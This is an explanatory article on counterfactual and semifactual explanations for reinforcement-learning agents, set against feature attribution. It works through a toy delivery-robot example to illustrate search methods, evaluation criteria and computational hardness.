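# Counterfactual explanations for "why not" questions about AI agents, and how they differ from feature attribution

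## What a "why not" question asks of an agent

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a specific change to the situation and what would have happened then. For example, a bank customer might learn that the lending software would have approved her loan if she had earned a little more. Researchers first developed these explanations for software that sorts cases into classes, and later applied them to AI agents, which repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action. People tend to want an explanation when an agent does one thing and they expected another, so they often ask, "Why not the other?"

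Most explanation methods in machine learning are feature attribution methods, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines the usual form of counterfactual, which has no scores, as a minimally altered version of the input that leads to a different output.

### A robot at a junction

An agent acts in an environment over many steps. At each step it receives a state, a description of the situation made up of features such as a position, a speed or the pixels of a game screen. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers use to mark progress or harm. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, adjusting it to collect more reward over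 time. The policy is usually a neural network, so nobody can read it as a list of rules.

What training pushes up is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1. The expected return of an action in a given state, also called its Q-value, is the average return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents learn estimates of these Q-values and take the action with the highest one.

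A toy example will serve throughout. A delivery robot reaches a junction where it can take a short corridor or a detour. Its state has three features: the number of people in the corridor, whether the corridor floor is wet, and the battery charge. Training has left it with these values:

- Q(short) = 10 − 4 × people − 3 if the floor is wet
- Q(detour) = 5.5, or 0.5 if the battery is below 20%

One afternoon, 2 people are in the corridor, the floor is wet and the battery is at 60%. The corridor is worth 10 − 8 − 3 = −1 and the detour 5.5, so the robot takes the detour. A user who expected it to take the corridor asks why it didn't. No real agent has values this easy to read, but in this example anyone can check an explanation by hand.

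### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened (the detour) the fact, and what the questioner has in mind instead (the corridor) the foil. Miller (2017) brought these terms to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Most authors in that literature hold that every why-question has a foil, even when the speaker leaves it out. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think that people sometimes ask only for the full causal story of a plain fact, usually out of curiosity, and turn to contrasts when something surprises them.

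The choice of foil changes the answer. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have led her to do that too.

Building on this observation, Lipton required an answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this condition with a barn fire. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and did not burn. A lit cigarette in the hay explains why the barn burned and they did not, because only the barn had one. For the robot, "it had a parcel to deliver" fails as oxygen does, because the parcel was an equally good reason to take the corridor.

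Lipton's condition is stricter than the one David Lewis had proposed, under which an answer need only cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. In Lewis's example, he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, supposes that both universities had invited him. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's condition rules it out because Oxford sent a matching invitation.

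Lipton's condition is harder to apply to agents because, as he points out, it works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as two barns or two patients. At the junction there was one robot in one state, and it never took the corridor, so something has to stand in for the missing case. Lipton suggests that the questioner is really asking a backward counterfactual: how would things have been different *earlier*, had the outcome been different? Such questions are badly indeterminate, because if a runner had not won his race, for example, any number of things might have been different beforehand.

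Naming a foil helps in two ways, which Lipton calls focusing and fixing. It focuses the question because "had the robot not taken the detour" covers stopping, turning back and entering the corridor, while "had it taken the corridor" covers only the last of these. It also fixes whatever the actual case and the comparison case share, so only their differences can count as the answer. A computer search for the nearest state in which the policy picks the foil has a similar effect, since the foil narrows the search and the nearness requirement limits what else can change.

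In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) requires a foil to be something the agent did not do but could have done instead of what it did. "Why didn't the robot fly over their heads?" fails this test because the robot could not have done that. When the questioner names no foil, Winikoff's method considers all valid foils and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them.

### Three readings of the same question

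Winikoff also separates two notions that many papers conflate. A contrastive question, such as "Why the detour rather than the corridor?", asks why the agent did something, with reference to an alternative. A counterfactual question, such as "What if the robot had gone into the corridor?", poses a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. Miller makes a related distinction. He calls the alternative *outcome* the foil and reserves "counterfactual" for the hypothetical case in which a *cause* is missing. A counterfactual can therefore answer a contrastive question, but so can other explanations, such as a statement of the agent's priorities.

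Other papers use "counterfactual" more loosely. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents (2026)* uses it for the foil itself, so the counterfactual to driving down road A is simply not driving down it. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of explanation in robotics, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) place three questions on the top rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from observing through intervening to imagining: why the robot did this instead of that, what would have happened had it acted differently, and what if the state had been different. All three require imagining something that was not the case, but they have different answers, and "why not the corridor?" can mean any of them.

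On what may be called the *state reading*, the user asks what would have had to be different for the robot to choose the corridor. One answer is that it would have gone in if the corridor had been empty, since the value would then have been 10 − 3 = 7, more than 5.5. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems (2026)* uses this reading when it defines a counterfactual explanation for an agent as a similar state in which the agent takes another action. It adds that researchers have so far applied these explanations only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. This kind of answer is a claim about the policy. Setting the number of people to zero and running the policy again shows what the robot would do in an empty corridor, but not how the corridor might become empty.

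Under the *outcome reading*, the question is what would have happened if the robot had entered the corridor as it was, wet and with two people in it. The state stays the same and only the action changes. The shortest answer is the difference in expected return, −1 against 5.5. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning (2024)* builds its method on this gap between the Q-values of two actions and calls it a "counterfactual difference". An answer can also describe what would have happened. *TalkToAgent (2025)*, a system in which a language model answers questions about a trained controller, was asked why "we" don't set two control inputs to 2.5 and 7.5 for 200 time steps. In its simulation of those settings, one of the two controlled quantities overshot its target, the other undershot, and the reward was much lower than under the controller's own choice.

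On this reading, the answer to a "why not" question is sometimes that little would have changed. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators (2024)* splits an agent's expected return into the rewards the agent predicts for each future time step. When a game-playing agent could either fire or do nothing, firing brought the next reward sooner, but the choice made no lasting difference, probably because an agent that waited would fire a moment later.

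One weakness of answers about outcomes is that the agent's own estimates can disagree with an accurate simulation. The −1 is the robot's own estimate. Suppose the two people would in fact have stepped aside at once. A simulation that models people well would then show a quick trip down the corridor, while the Q-values would still predict a bad one. The Q-values would explain the robot's choice even though the simulation showed it was a mistake. A surprised user may well be asking because the agent's estimates were wrong in this way.

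In the *goal reading*, the person asking wants to know what in the agent's aims or training rules the corridor out. Winikoff's agents suit this reading well because programmers write their goals down as a tree of options. In such programs, "desires" and "beliefs" are entries in a data structure, and a "valuing" records that one option ranks above another. One of his agents fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office (which ruled out her coffee machine) and that kitchen coffee ranks above coffee from the shop. Asked why it got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the agent gives only two parts, that it had its own card and that it ranks using that card above using someone else's. The contrast filters the full explanation. Winikoff tested this filter on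 1,000 randomly generated goal trees and found that it shortened explanations significantly.

A learned policy has no such tree to filter. The goal answer for the robot is that training set a penalty of 4 for each person in the way, so two people outweigh the advantage of the short route even on a dry floor, where the corridor would have a value of 2. That penalty appears in the formula here, but in a neural network somebody would have to recover it from the reward function or the training history.

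The wording of the question rarely shows which reading the user means. A building manager who wants the robot to use the corridor more needs to know how people and floors affect its choice. An engineer who suspects a fault needs to know how the corridor trip would have gone. Someone who finds the robot timid is asking about the penalty of 4.

### Features and examples

Answers on the state reading come in two forms. A feature-based counterfactual states changes to named features, such as "if the corridor had been empty". An example-based counterfactual shows a complete alternative state, or a sequence of states, either recorded or generated. For the robot, this might be a log entry from the same morning that shows it going through the corridor with nobody there, a dry floor and the battery at 85%. Because the log entry records a real event, it gives the user the second actual case that Lipton's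 condition requires, but the user has to work out which of the three differences mattered.

You can't reliably tell what a paper contains from either label. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches (2021)*, a survey, defines example-based explanations as ones that use particular instances from the dataset. It includes counterfactuals among them, although it describes a counterfactual as a set of required changes to the input, which need not match any instance in the data. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events (2020)* instead classes counterfactuals as "feature-highlighting explanations". *QUCE (2024)* distinguishes counterfactual examples (any input that gets a different output) from "counterfactual feature attribution", which uses both the original and the counterfactual to score each feature. Some authors also write "feature-based explanation" when they mean plain attribution.

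Users, as well as researchers, can confuse counterfactuals with feature attribution. The user study behind *EUCA (2021)* showed participants a counterfactual as two cases with different predictions and the differing features highlighted. Some participants could not tell it from feature attribution, which also highlights features. Attribution highlights the features that were important for the prediction, whereas a counterfactual highlights those that would need to change for the prediction to be different. A reader who confuses the two can get the wrong idea of what to do next.

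### Where counterfactuals sit among explanation methods

Researchers have built several other kinds of explanation for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table follows the classification used in the review in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022). The table's last row comes from the paper's discussion of counterfactuals.

| Method | What the user gets | Scope | Access to the agent | Audience |
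|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, mainly saliency maps (heat maps over an image) | Scores for parts of the current state | One decision | Internals for methods that use gradients; outputs only for methods that disturb the input | Developers and experts |
| Behaviour summaries | A selection of telling moments | Whole policy | Works with any type of model | Everyone |
| Surrogate models | A readable imitation of the policy, such as a decision tree | Whole policy | Tied to a type of model | Developers and experts |
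| Contrastive explanations | A comparison of fact and foil by outcome or by objective | Mostly one decision | Works with any type of model | Everyone |
| Counterfactual explanations | A change that would have led to the foil | One decision | Internals or outputs only, depending on the method | Mainly non-experts |

The access column makes the summaries look somewhat better than they are. Gajcin and Dusparic note that current methods of this kind need the agent's value estimates, which can be inexact. One well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the states in which the best and worst actions differ most in Q-value. It would show a viewer the robot's afternoon at the junction, where the gap is 6.5. It would probably skip a moment with one person and a dry floor, where the corridor has a value of 6 and the alternative 5.5, although a user might well find that close choice more puzzling.

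A deeper surrogate decision tree imitates the policy better but is harder to read. Saliency maps explain an action only through the current state, so they cannot show an agent's plan or current goal.

Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and classifies methods differently, by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. He finds no agreed taxonomy and observes that counterfactuals are under-represented. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys, including his, and counted 192 papers that explain whole policies, 105 that explain single actions and only 11 that explain one particular run.

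They also describe a problem that falls between those groups. For example, a music recommender that can draw on millions of songs might play *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of all requests. That pattern is odd, even though no single choice of the song needs explaining. A "why not" question about one decision, such as "why not another song?", will therefore miss faults of this sort, however good the answer.

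### What may change, and what needs explaining

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition of a counterfactual taken from work on classifiers is too narrow for agents. The standard template, due to Wachter and colleagues, is "if certain *variables* had taken other values, the model would have returned another *score*." For a classifier, the variables are input features and the score is the predicted class. Gajcin and Dusparic broaden both terms. An agent's behaviour may depend on its state features, its current goal, its preference among competing objectives, an unexpected event, or the social and legal expectations it has to meet. The behaviour to be explained may be a single action, a plan (a longer course of action) or the whole policy. Combining these five factors with the three types of behaviour gives a grid of fifteen kinds of counterfactual, and each example below fills one cell.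 The examples with the taxi and the two cars are theirs, and the rest use the robot.

| What changes | Example | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Had the corridor been empty, the robot would have turned into it. | Action |
| Goal | Had the taxi been delivering its present passenger instead of collecting another, it would have taken the shorter route. | Plan |
| Objective | Had the car preferred safety to speed, it would have slowed down and avoided the crash. | Action |
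| Event | Had nothing blocked the shorter road, the car would have taken it. | Plan |
| Expectation | Had there been no rule that robots give way to staff, the robot would use the corridor as a matter of course. | Policy |

The wider columns are useful because single actions are often too small to ask about. A passenger in a driverless car is much more likely to ask why it chose one road over another than why it turned its wheel by a few degrees. All the counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning that Gajcin and Dusparic found in 2022 fall in just one of the fifteen cells, where a single action is explained by changing features.

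The grid is better as a list of possibilities than as a set of sharp categories, because its rows overlap. For example, two people in a corridor are a feature of the robot's state and may also be an unexpected event. Gajcin and Dusparic take the five factors from a causal model by Dazeley and colleagues but leave out the model's links between them.

The goal and objective rows also rely on being able to switch an agent's goal or preferences without changing anything else about the agent. This is possible for a taxi that alternates between collecting and delivering passengers, but not for the robot, because its priorities are fixed by the 4 and the 3 in its value formula, and changing them means training a different robot. The policy column raises a similar difficulty, because an agent does not pick its policy at a junction the way it picks a route.

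The grid has no cell for the outcome reading, because every row covers a change to something that led to the choice, and none covers what would have happened if the agent had chosen the foil. Gajcin and Dusparic classify comparisons with the foil's outcome as contrastive explanations, while *TalkToAgent* and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* call them counterfactual.

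## Feature-based counterfactuals and the search for the smallest change

Most methods for computing feature-based counterfactuals come from a proposal about the law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted companies to explain automated decisions without disclosing how their software works or expecting the public to understand it. Explanations that follow their template describe how the decision would change if certain variables had different values and all the others stayed the same.

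Many counterfactual statements can be true of the same decision. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal one makes the smallest possible change, and most of the technical work since has gone into defining "smallest" and searching for that change.

### The loss, term by term

Take a trained model f, an original input x and a desired output y′. The counterfactual is the input x′ that makes this quantity smallest:

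L = λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is proportional to the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output. The second term is the distance between the original input and the changed one. The number λ sets how heavily the output difference counts relative to the input change. The search adjusts the input while the network's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

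For an agent, x is the state, f is the policy and y′ is the foil. Actions are categories and can't be subtracted from one another, so f has to be a number that the choice depends on, such as the probability that the policy gives to the foil. For the delivery robot, a convenient number is the margin Q(short) − Q(detour), because the robot takes the corridor whenever the margin is above zero. With more than two actions, the foil has to score higher than all the others, not just the fact. The table gives the margin for the original state and for seven changes to it, where "low battery" means below 20%.

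| Change to the state | Q(short) | Q(detour) | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2 people, wet floor, 60% battery) | −1 | 5.5 | −6.5 | Detour |
| Dry floor | 2 | 5.5 | −3.5 | Detour |
| One person | 3 | 5.5 | −2.5 | Detour |
| Low battery | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Detour |
| Empty corridor | 7 | 5.5 | +1.5 | Corridor |
| One person, dry floor | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | Corridor |
| Dry floor, low battery | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | Corridor |
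| One person, low battery | 3 | 0.5 | +2.5 | Corridor |

The choice of λ determines which change has the lowest loss. Suppose the target y′ is a margin of 0, the tipping point, and the distance counts 1 for each person removed, 1 for changing the floor and 1 for changing the battery. With λ at 0.01, changing nothing has the lowest loss, 0.42. With λ at 0.1, a low battery alone has the lowest loss, about 1.23, but the robot would still take the detour. The search finds a change that works only when λ is larger, such as 1, where one person and a dry floor give the lowest loss, 2.25. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

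The squared term penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. An empty corridor that overshoots by 1.5 gets the same penalty as a low battery that falls short by 1.5, though only the empty corridor changes the robot's decision. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) replaced the squared error with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the output is safely past the decision threshold. They argued that pushing a classifier's output all the way to 0 or 1 requires bigger changes than the person needs.

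The distance d matters at least as much. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a recorded value and the median, and adding up the results. A change then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Sums of absolute differences tend to concentrate the change in a few features, whereas squared differences tend to spread it over many.

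Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance measure affects counterfactuals, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission exam score and race, which the data code as 0 or 1. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactuals included race values of 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and only the exam score changed, except that the counterfactuals for both black students in the sample also changed their race to white. This exposed the model's dependence on race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it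 describes only some of what the decision depends on.

For a feature with two values, such as the wet floor, more than half of the records normally share one value, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Mothilal and colleagues avoid this by counting 1 for each categorical feature that changes and 0 for each that doesn't. They acknowledge that this ignores how hard a change would be, even though getting a new degree is far harder than most other changes of category.

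### Ways of searching

**Gradient descent** starts from an input, calculates which direction of change in each feature would lower the loss, takes a small step that way and repeats. Wachter and colleagues start several runs from random points because a single run can get stuck in a local minimum. The method is fast on neural networks but needs a model whose output changes smoothly. It would do badly at the junction. The detour's value stays the same as the battery charge changes, except for a sudden drop at 20%, so at 60% the gradient for the battery is zero and the search leaves it unchanged. The gradient for the number of people is not zero, but on a wet floor the margin reaches 0 at 0.375 people, which someone then has to round down to an empty corridor.

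*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents **growing spheres**, a method that needs no gradients and no data other than the input being explained. The algorithm samples random points in a small ball around that input. If any of them gets a different decision, it halves the radius and samples again until none does. Then it samples in wider and wider shells until a point flips the decision, and it keeps the closest such point. That point usually differs from the original in every feature, so a second stage resets features to their original values one by one, smallest change first, and stops just before the decision flips back. In one example, a classifier used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be popular. The method explained one unpopular article with two changes, both to do with how widely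 readers had shared related material.

The second stage is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a step. Suppose the first stage finds a state with one person, a dry floor and a low battery. Resetting the battery leaves "one person, dry floor", resetting the floor leaves "one person, low battery", and resetting the people leaves "dry floor, low battery". Each answer is correct and none can shrink further, so the answer the user hears depends on which feature the search resets first. From this starting point, the search never reaches the empty corridor, the only answer that changes a single feature.

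*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) uses **genetic search**, which imitates breeding. The algorithm starts with a population of random inputs that all get a different decision from the original. It then repeatedly selects those nearest the original, changes some of their feature values at random, swaps values between pairs, and discards any new inputs that get the original decision. Users can specify a particular output, which for an agent would be the foil, and can freeze a feature or restrict it to a range. The method needs only the model's outputs and handles both numerical and categorical features, but it doesn't guarantee finding the closest counterfactual.

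Exact search does give that guarantee where states are discrete. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, December 2025) presents a method for agents whose states consist of a handful of named factors. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus 1 for each categorical factor that differs. Starting from the original state, the algorithm queries the policy in every state one step away, then two steps away, and so on, continuing outwards only from states in which the agent still takes the original action. This yields all the nearest counterfactuals, as well as the connected set of states around the original in which the action stays the same, which Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region.

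If the corridor holds at most three people and the battery is either low or not, the robot has 16 possible states. Its robustness region covers 8 of them, and four counterfactuals, shown in the last four rows of the table, tie for nearest at two steps. If the battery is measured in percentage points instead, the two counterfactuals with a low battery are 42 steps away, and only the other two remain nearest. The robot is the same in both cases, so the nearest counterfactuals depend on how its state is described. Elashkin and Grumberg accept this dependence and leave the choice of description to the user.

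One test of the method used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects and delivers a passenger. In one state, the taxi is beside its passenger and should pick them up. An untrained agent drove into a wall instead, and the 9 states in its robustness region followed no clear logic. Halfway through training and at the end, the agent picked the passenger up, and the region had shrunk to 3 states that differed only in the destination, which doesn't matter for a pickup. In a second state, the taxi had to drive to a passenger. The half-trained agent went the wrong way, with a region of 1 state, while the fully trained agent went the right way, with a region of 125. In a second environment, a small empty room, one decision to move forward had a region of 16 states. Another had a region of only 2, and moving the agent by one cell changed its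 action.

A small region is thus a good sign for a pickup but a bad one for steering, so its size means little unless we know how precise the action should be. The pattern also comes from a few chosen states in two toy environments. STACHE is further limited for "why not" questions because it searches for the nearest state where the agent takes *any* other action. A user who names a foil needs a search that continues past states where the agent does some third thing, and the nearest state that produces the foil may be much further away.

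### Judging the result

Researchers compare counterfactuals on several criteria, of which five recur in work on named features.

| Criterion | What it asks | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the agent take the foil in the changed state? | Run the policy there; for a set of answers, the share of distinct ones that pass |
| Proximity | How far is the changed state from the original? | Average distance over the features |
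| Sparsity | How few features change? | Share of features left alone |
| Actionability | Could anyone make the change? | Frozen features and permitted ranges that the search must respect |
| Causal consistency | Do the new values fit together as causes and effects? | A causal model, or rules that filter out impossible combinations |

Validity is the only criterion with a yes-or-no answer that a single run of the policy can determine. Proximity depends on the chosen distance measure, and Gajcin and Dusparic complain that methods are hard to compare because they use different measures. Of the fourteen methods for classifiers that they tabulate, all address validity and proximity, twelve address actionability, seven address sparsity, and only four address causality.

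With agents, whether a counterfactual is actionable also depends on whether the environment's rules allow the change. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a game in which the goal's position is a feature of the state, but no move can change it. It would be true but useless to tell a player that the agent would have turned left if the goal had been elsewhere.

A causally consistent counterfactual accounts for the other changes that its own changes would cause. Mothilal and colleagues mention a counterfactual in which someone earns a higher degree and becomes younger. In the robot example, suppose the two people are cleaners and the floor is wet because they are mopping it. "No people and a wet floor" would then be an unusual state, since the floor would have been dry without the cleaners. The claim about the policy still holds, because the robot assigns that state a value of 7 whether or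 not it ever occurs. But a manager who sent the cleaners away would find a dry, empty corridor, which has a value of 10.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models. They argue that treating the variables as independent suits a person who wants to check whether a company holds a wrong figure about her, and that an accurate causal model is very hard to build, let alone explain to the public. This defence works when the user wants to know what the policy responds to, but it is weaker when the user plans to act on the answer.

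### Four correct answers

At the junction, four different explanations are valid, and none includes an unnecessary change. The corridor's value is 6.5 below the detour's. Removing a person narrows the gap by 4, drying the floor narrows it by 3, and a low battery narrows it by 5 because the detour then loses most of its value. Closing the gap takes any two of these steps. Removing both people counts as two steps, though it changes only one feature. Gajcin and Dusparic call this multiplicity of valid explanations the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently.

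A method that favors sparsity picks the empty corridor, which changes one feature where the others change two. Under STACHE's distance, all four counterfactuals tie. Under a MAD-weighted distance (with a change of floor counting as 1), the choice depends on how much the number of people in the corridor usually varies. If the MAD of that number is 2, the empty corridor is at distance 1 and the next closest option, one person and a dry floor, is at 1.5. If the MAD is 0.5, the distances are 4 and 3, so the second option is closer. If the manager says that nobody can keep people out of the corridor, freezing that feature leaves only "dry floor, low battery". This describes the policy correctly but is hardly useful as advice, because no one would drain a robot's battery to avoid a detour.

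To avoid forcing the choice, a search can treat the criteria as separate objectives instead of adding them into one loss. *counterfactuals* (2023), which presents an R package, includes a genetic search by Dandl and colleagues that does this. It returns all candidates that no other candidate beats on every criterion. In the quiet corridor described above, it would return both the empty corridor, which changes fewer features, and the single person on a dry floor, which has a lower cost, so the user would see the trade-off.

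Another way is to aim for variety. The method of Mothilal and colleagues, known as DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals at once. Its loss averages the hinge term and the distance over the set and then subtracts a reward for diversity, the determinant of a table K whose entries are

K(i, j) = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K(1, 2)². If they are identical, their distance is 0, so K(1, 2) is 1 and the reward is 0. The reward approaches 1 as the distance grows. The empty corridor and "one person, dry floor" are two steps apart and have a reward of 0.89, while the empty corridor and "dry floor, low battery" are four steps apart and have a reward of 0.96. DiCE would therefore tend to favour the second pair, which together mention all three features. A user told only "if the corridor had been empty" would not learn that the battery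 matters.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly 100% of the counterfactuals it returned were distinct and valid, however many they requested, up to ten. Methods without the diversity term returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. The diversity term also made DiCE's counterfactuals less close to the original input, since a varied set has to include some that are further away.

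Showing several answers also helps with the problem that almost identical inputs can get quite different explanations. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) measures this by running the same algorithm on an input and on a slightly altered copy, then comparing the two sets of counterfactuals. The paper's own method, which also relies on diversity, gave more stable sets than DiCE in most cases. If a robot reaches nearly the same junction every few minutes, explanations that cite people one time and batteries the next would seem arbitrary even if each were correct.

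### "Even if"

Drying the floor does not change the robot's choice, and saying so can be an explanation in itself: "Even if the floor had been dry, I would have taken the detour." Psychologists call a statement like this a semifactual, because it describes a change that leaves the outcome the same. Here it could save the manager from drying the floor needlessly.

A counterfactual should be the nearest state in which the agent acts differently, whereas a semifactual is more informative the more it changes the state without changing the action. But even a large change is uninformative if it favors the action the agent already took. "Even if there had been three people" is true of the robot, but a third person is just one more reason for the detour. Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore prefer changes that make a different action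 more likely without producing it. They also want the change to be surprising, close in time, and consistent with the agent's normal behavior. Because an agent acts over many steps, they wrote two algorithms, one that looks for changes in the steps leading up to the decision and one that looks at the steps after it. In two test environments, these produced semifactuals that were easier to reach, more faithful to the agent's policy, and more varied than those of an earlier method made for classifiers.

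Another definition uses the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The robot's detour has two such sets. It takes the detour with two people and a wet floor at any battery level, and with two people and a 60% battery on any floor. The people appear in both sets, so their importance is clearer here than in the list of four counterfactuals.

Gajcin and colleagues cite psychological findings that semifactuals make an outcome seem more inevitable and upset people less than counterfactuals, which can sound like blame. That sense of inevitability could mislead people, because a semifactual on its own rules out only one remedy. "Even if the floor had been dry" may leave the manager thinking that nothing would have helped, when an empty corridor would have.

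### When the smallest change means nothing to a person

Tiny changes to many pixels, invisible to a person, can make an image recognition network give a completely different label. The altered images are called adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues concede that finding one is essentially the same task as finding a counterfactual, since both involve finding the smallest change that flips the output. Sharma and colleagues ran their genetic search on a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.46% accuracy, and the counterfactual images looked almost identical to the originals. They considered this result useful because the average distance to the nearest counterfactual measures how hard a model is to fool. But a scatter of faint grey dots doesn't help a person understand why the network didn't give a different label. An agent that takes pixels as input, as agents for video games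 do, can have the same problem.

Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close, and that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They also note that the standard methods for making adversarial images favour small changes to many variables, which a sparse distance discourages. But they don't claim to have solved the problem, and say that counterfactuals will not be reliable for natural images until researchers can better describe what real images are like.

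Laugel and colleagues defend such points on different grounds. They aim to explain the classifier rather than the reality it approximates, so they accept an absurd example if the classifier really does respond to it. This is reasonable for an engineer looking for faults, who should want to know that three stray pixels can make the robot turn around, but the surprised user at the junction is asking a different question.

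The objection is much weaker for named features, because a change such as "one person fewer" cannot be invisible. It still applies in part, because a combination of familiar features may never occur in practice. Asking for realistic states also conflicts with asking for near ones. *CountARFactuals* (2024) explains that if all the common cases lie far from the boundary between two decisions, the closest point across that boundary must be unusual. It therefore treats closeness and realism as competing objectives. Methods that generate or retrieve whole states give more weight to realism.

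### When the smallest change is too hard to find

The other objection is that the search may take too much computing time. Three yes-or-no features make 8 states, which a computer can check one by one, but 60 such features make about a billion billion. A clever algorithm might avoid checking them all. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what has been proved about this, and the answer depends on the type of model. For a decision tree or a single artificial neuron, an algorithm can find the smallest change in polynomial time, meaning the time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For ordinary neural networks, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete. A proposed counterfactual is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and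 most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Semifactuals of the "smallest sufficient set" kind are probably even harder to compute for these networks.

In January 2026 Artelt and colleagues proved that even finding an approximately optimal counterfactual is intractable in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's loss within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for neural networks with just one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and models that classify by nearest neighbours. The proofs build models that encode a hard logic puzzle, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would solve the puzzle in polynomial time.

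These results describe worst cases for inputs made of yes-or-no features. For continuous features, such as speeds and distances, the question is largely open. Artelt and colleagues say that heuristics without any guarantee often give useful explanations, and they suggest that researchers look for reasonable counterfactuals instead of insisting on the best one. They add that applications that need the exact optimum may have to avoid some types of model.

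The theory does not contradict STACHE either. The shortened version of STACHE stops at the distance of the nearest counterfactual, so the amount of computation depends on how many states lie within that distance. When two small steps are enough to flip a decision, the search ends quickly even if the full state space is huge. The search becomes slow when a decision is very stable and the state has many factors.

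Computational hardness makes it difficult to verify that a counterfactual is the smallest change. One run of the policy can confirm that the robot would have entered an empty corridor, whichever method proposed that counterfactual. Confirming that no smaller change would have had the same effect requires ruling out every nearer state, which may be impossible in practice for a large network. An explanation from a heuristic search can therefore be true and still lead a user to change more than necessary.

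## Example-based counterfactuals that show a whole alternative situation

Example-based methods look for a whole state in which the agent takes the foil, instead of a list of changes to named features. Some retrieve a state the agent has already visited, some generate a new one with a neural network, and some run the environment until a suitable one appears. Plausibility (whether the state could occur in the agent's environment) and reachability (how few actions separate it from the original state) matter more here than for methods that change named features.

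### Retrieving a state from the log

Retrieval needs a record of past states and the agent's action in each, along with a measure of distance between states. The program returns the state closest to the one being explained in which the agent took the foil. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by looking up old ones, call this state the nearest unlike neighbour.

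Suppose the delivery robot's log holds two states, A and B, in which it took the short corridor.

| State | People | Floor | Battery | Q(short) | Q(detour) | Distance | Distance with people ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | Wet | 60% | −1 | 5.5 | – | – |
| A | 0 | Wet | 55% | 7 | 5.5 | 2.05 | 0.72 |
| B | 1 | Dry | 62% | 6 | 5.5 | 2.02 | 1.35 |

Both distances are sums of absolute differences, where a change between a wet and a dry floor counts as 1 and the battery charge is divided by 100. If each person counts as 1, B is slightly closer, so the user sees a dry corridor with one person in it. If the program divides the number of people by 3, the most the corridor holds, A is much closer, so the user sees an empty corridor with a wet floor.

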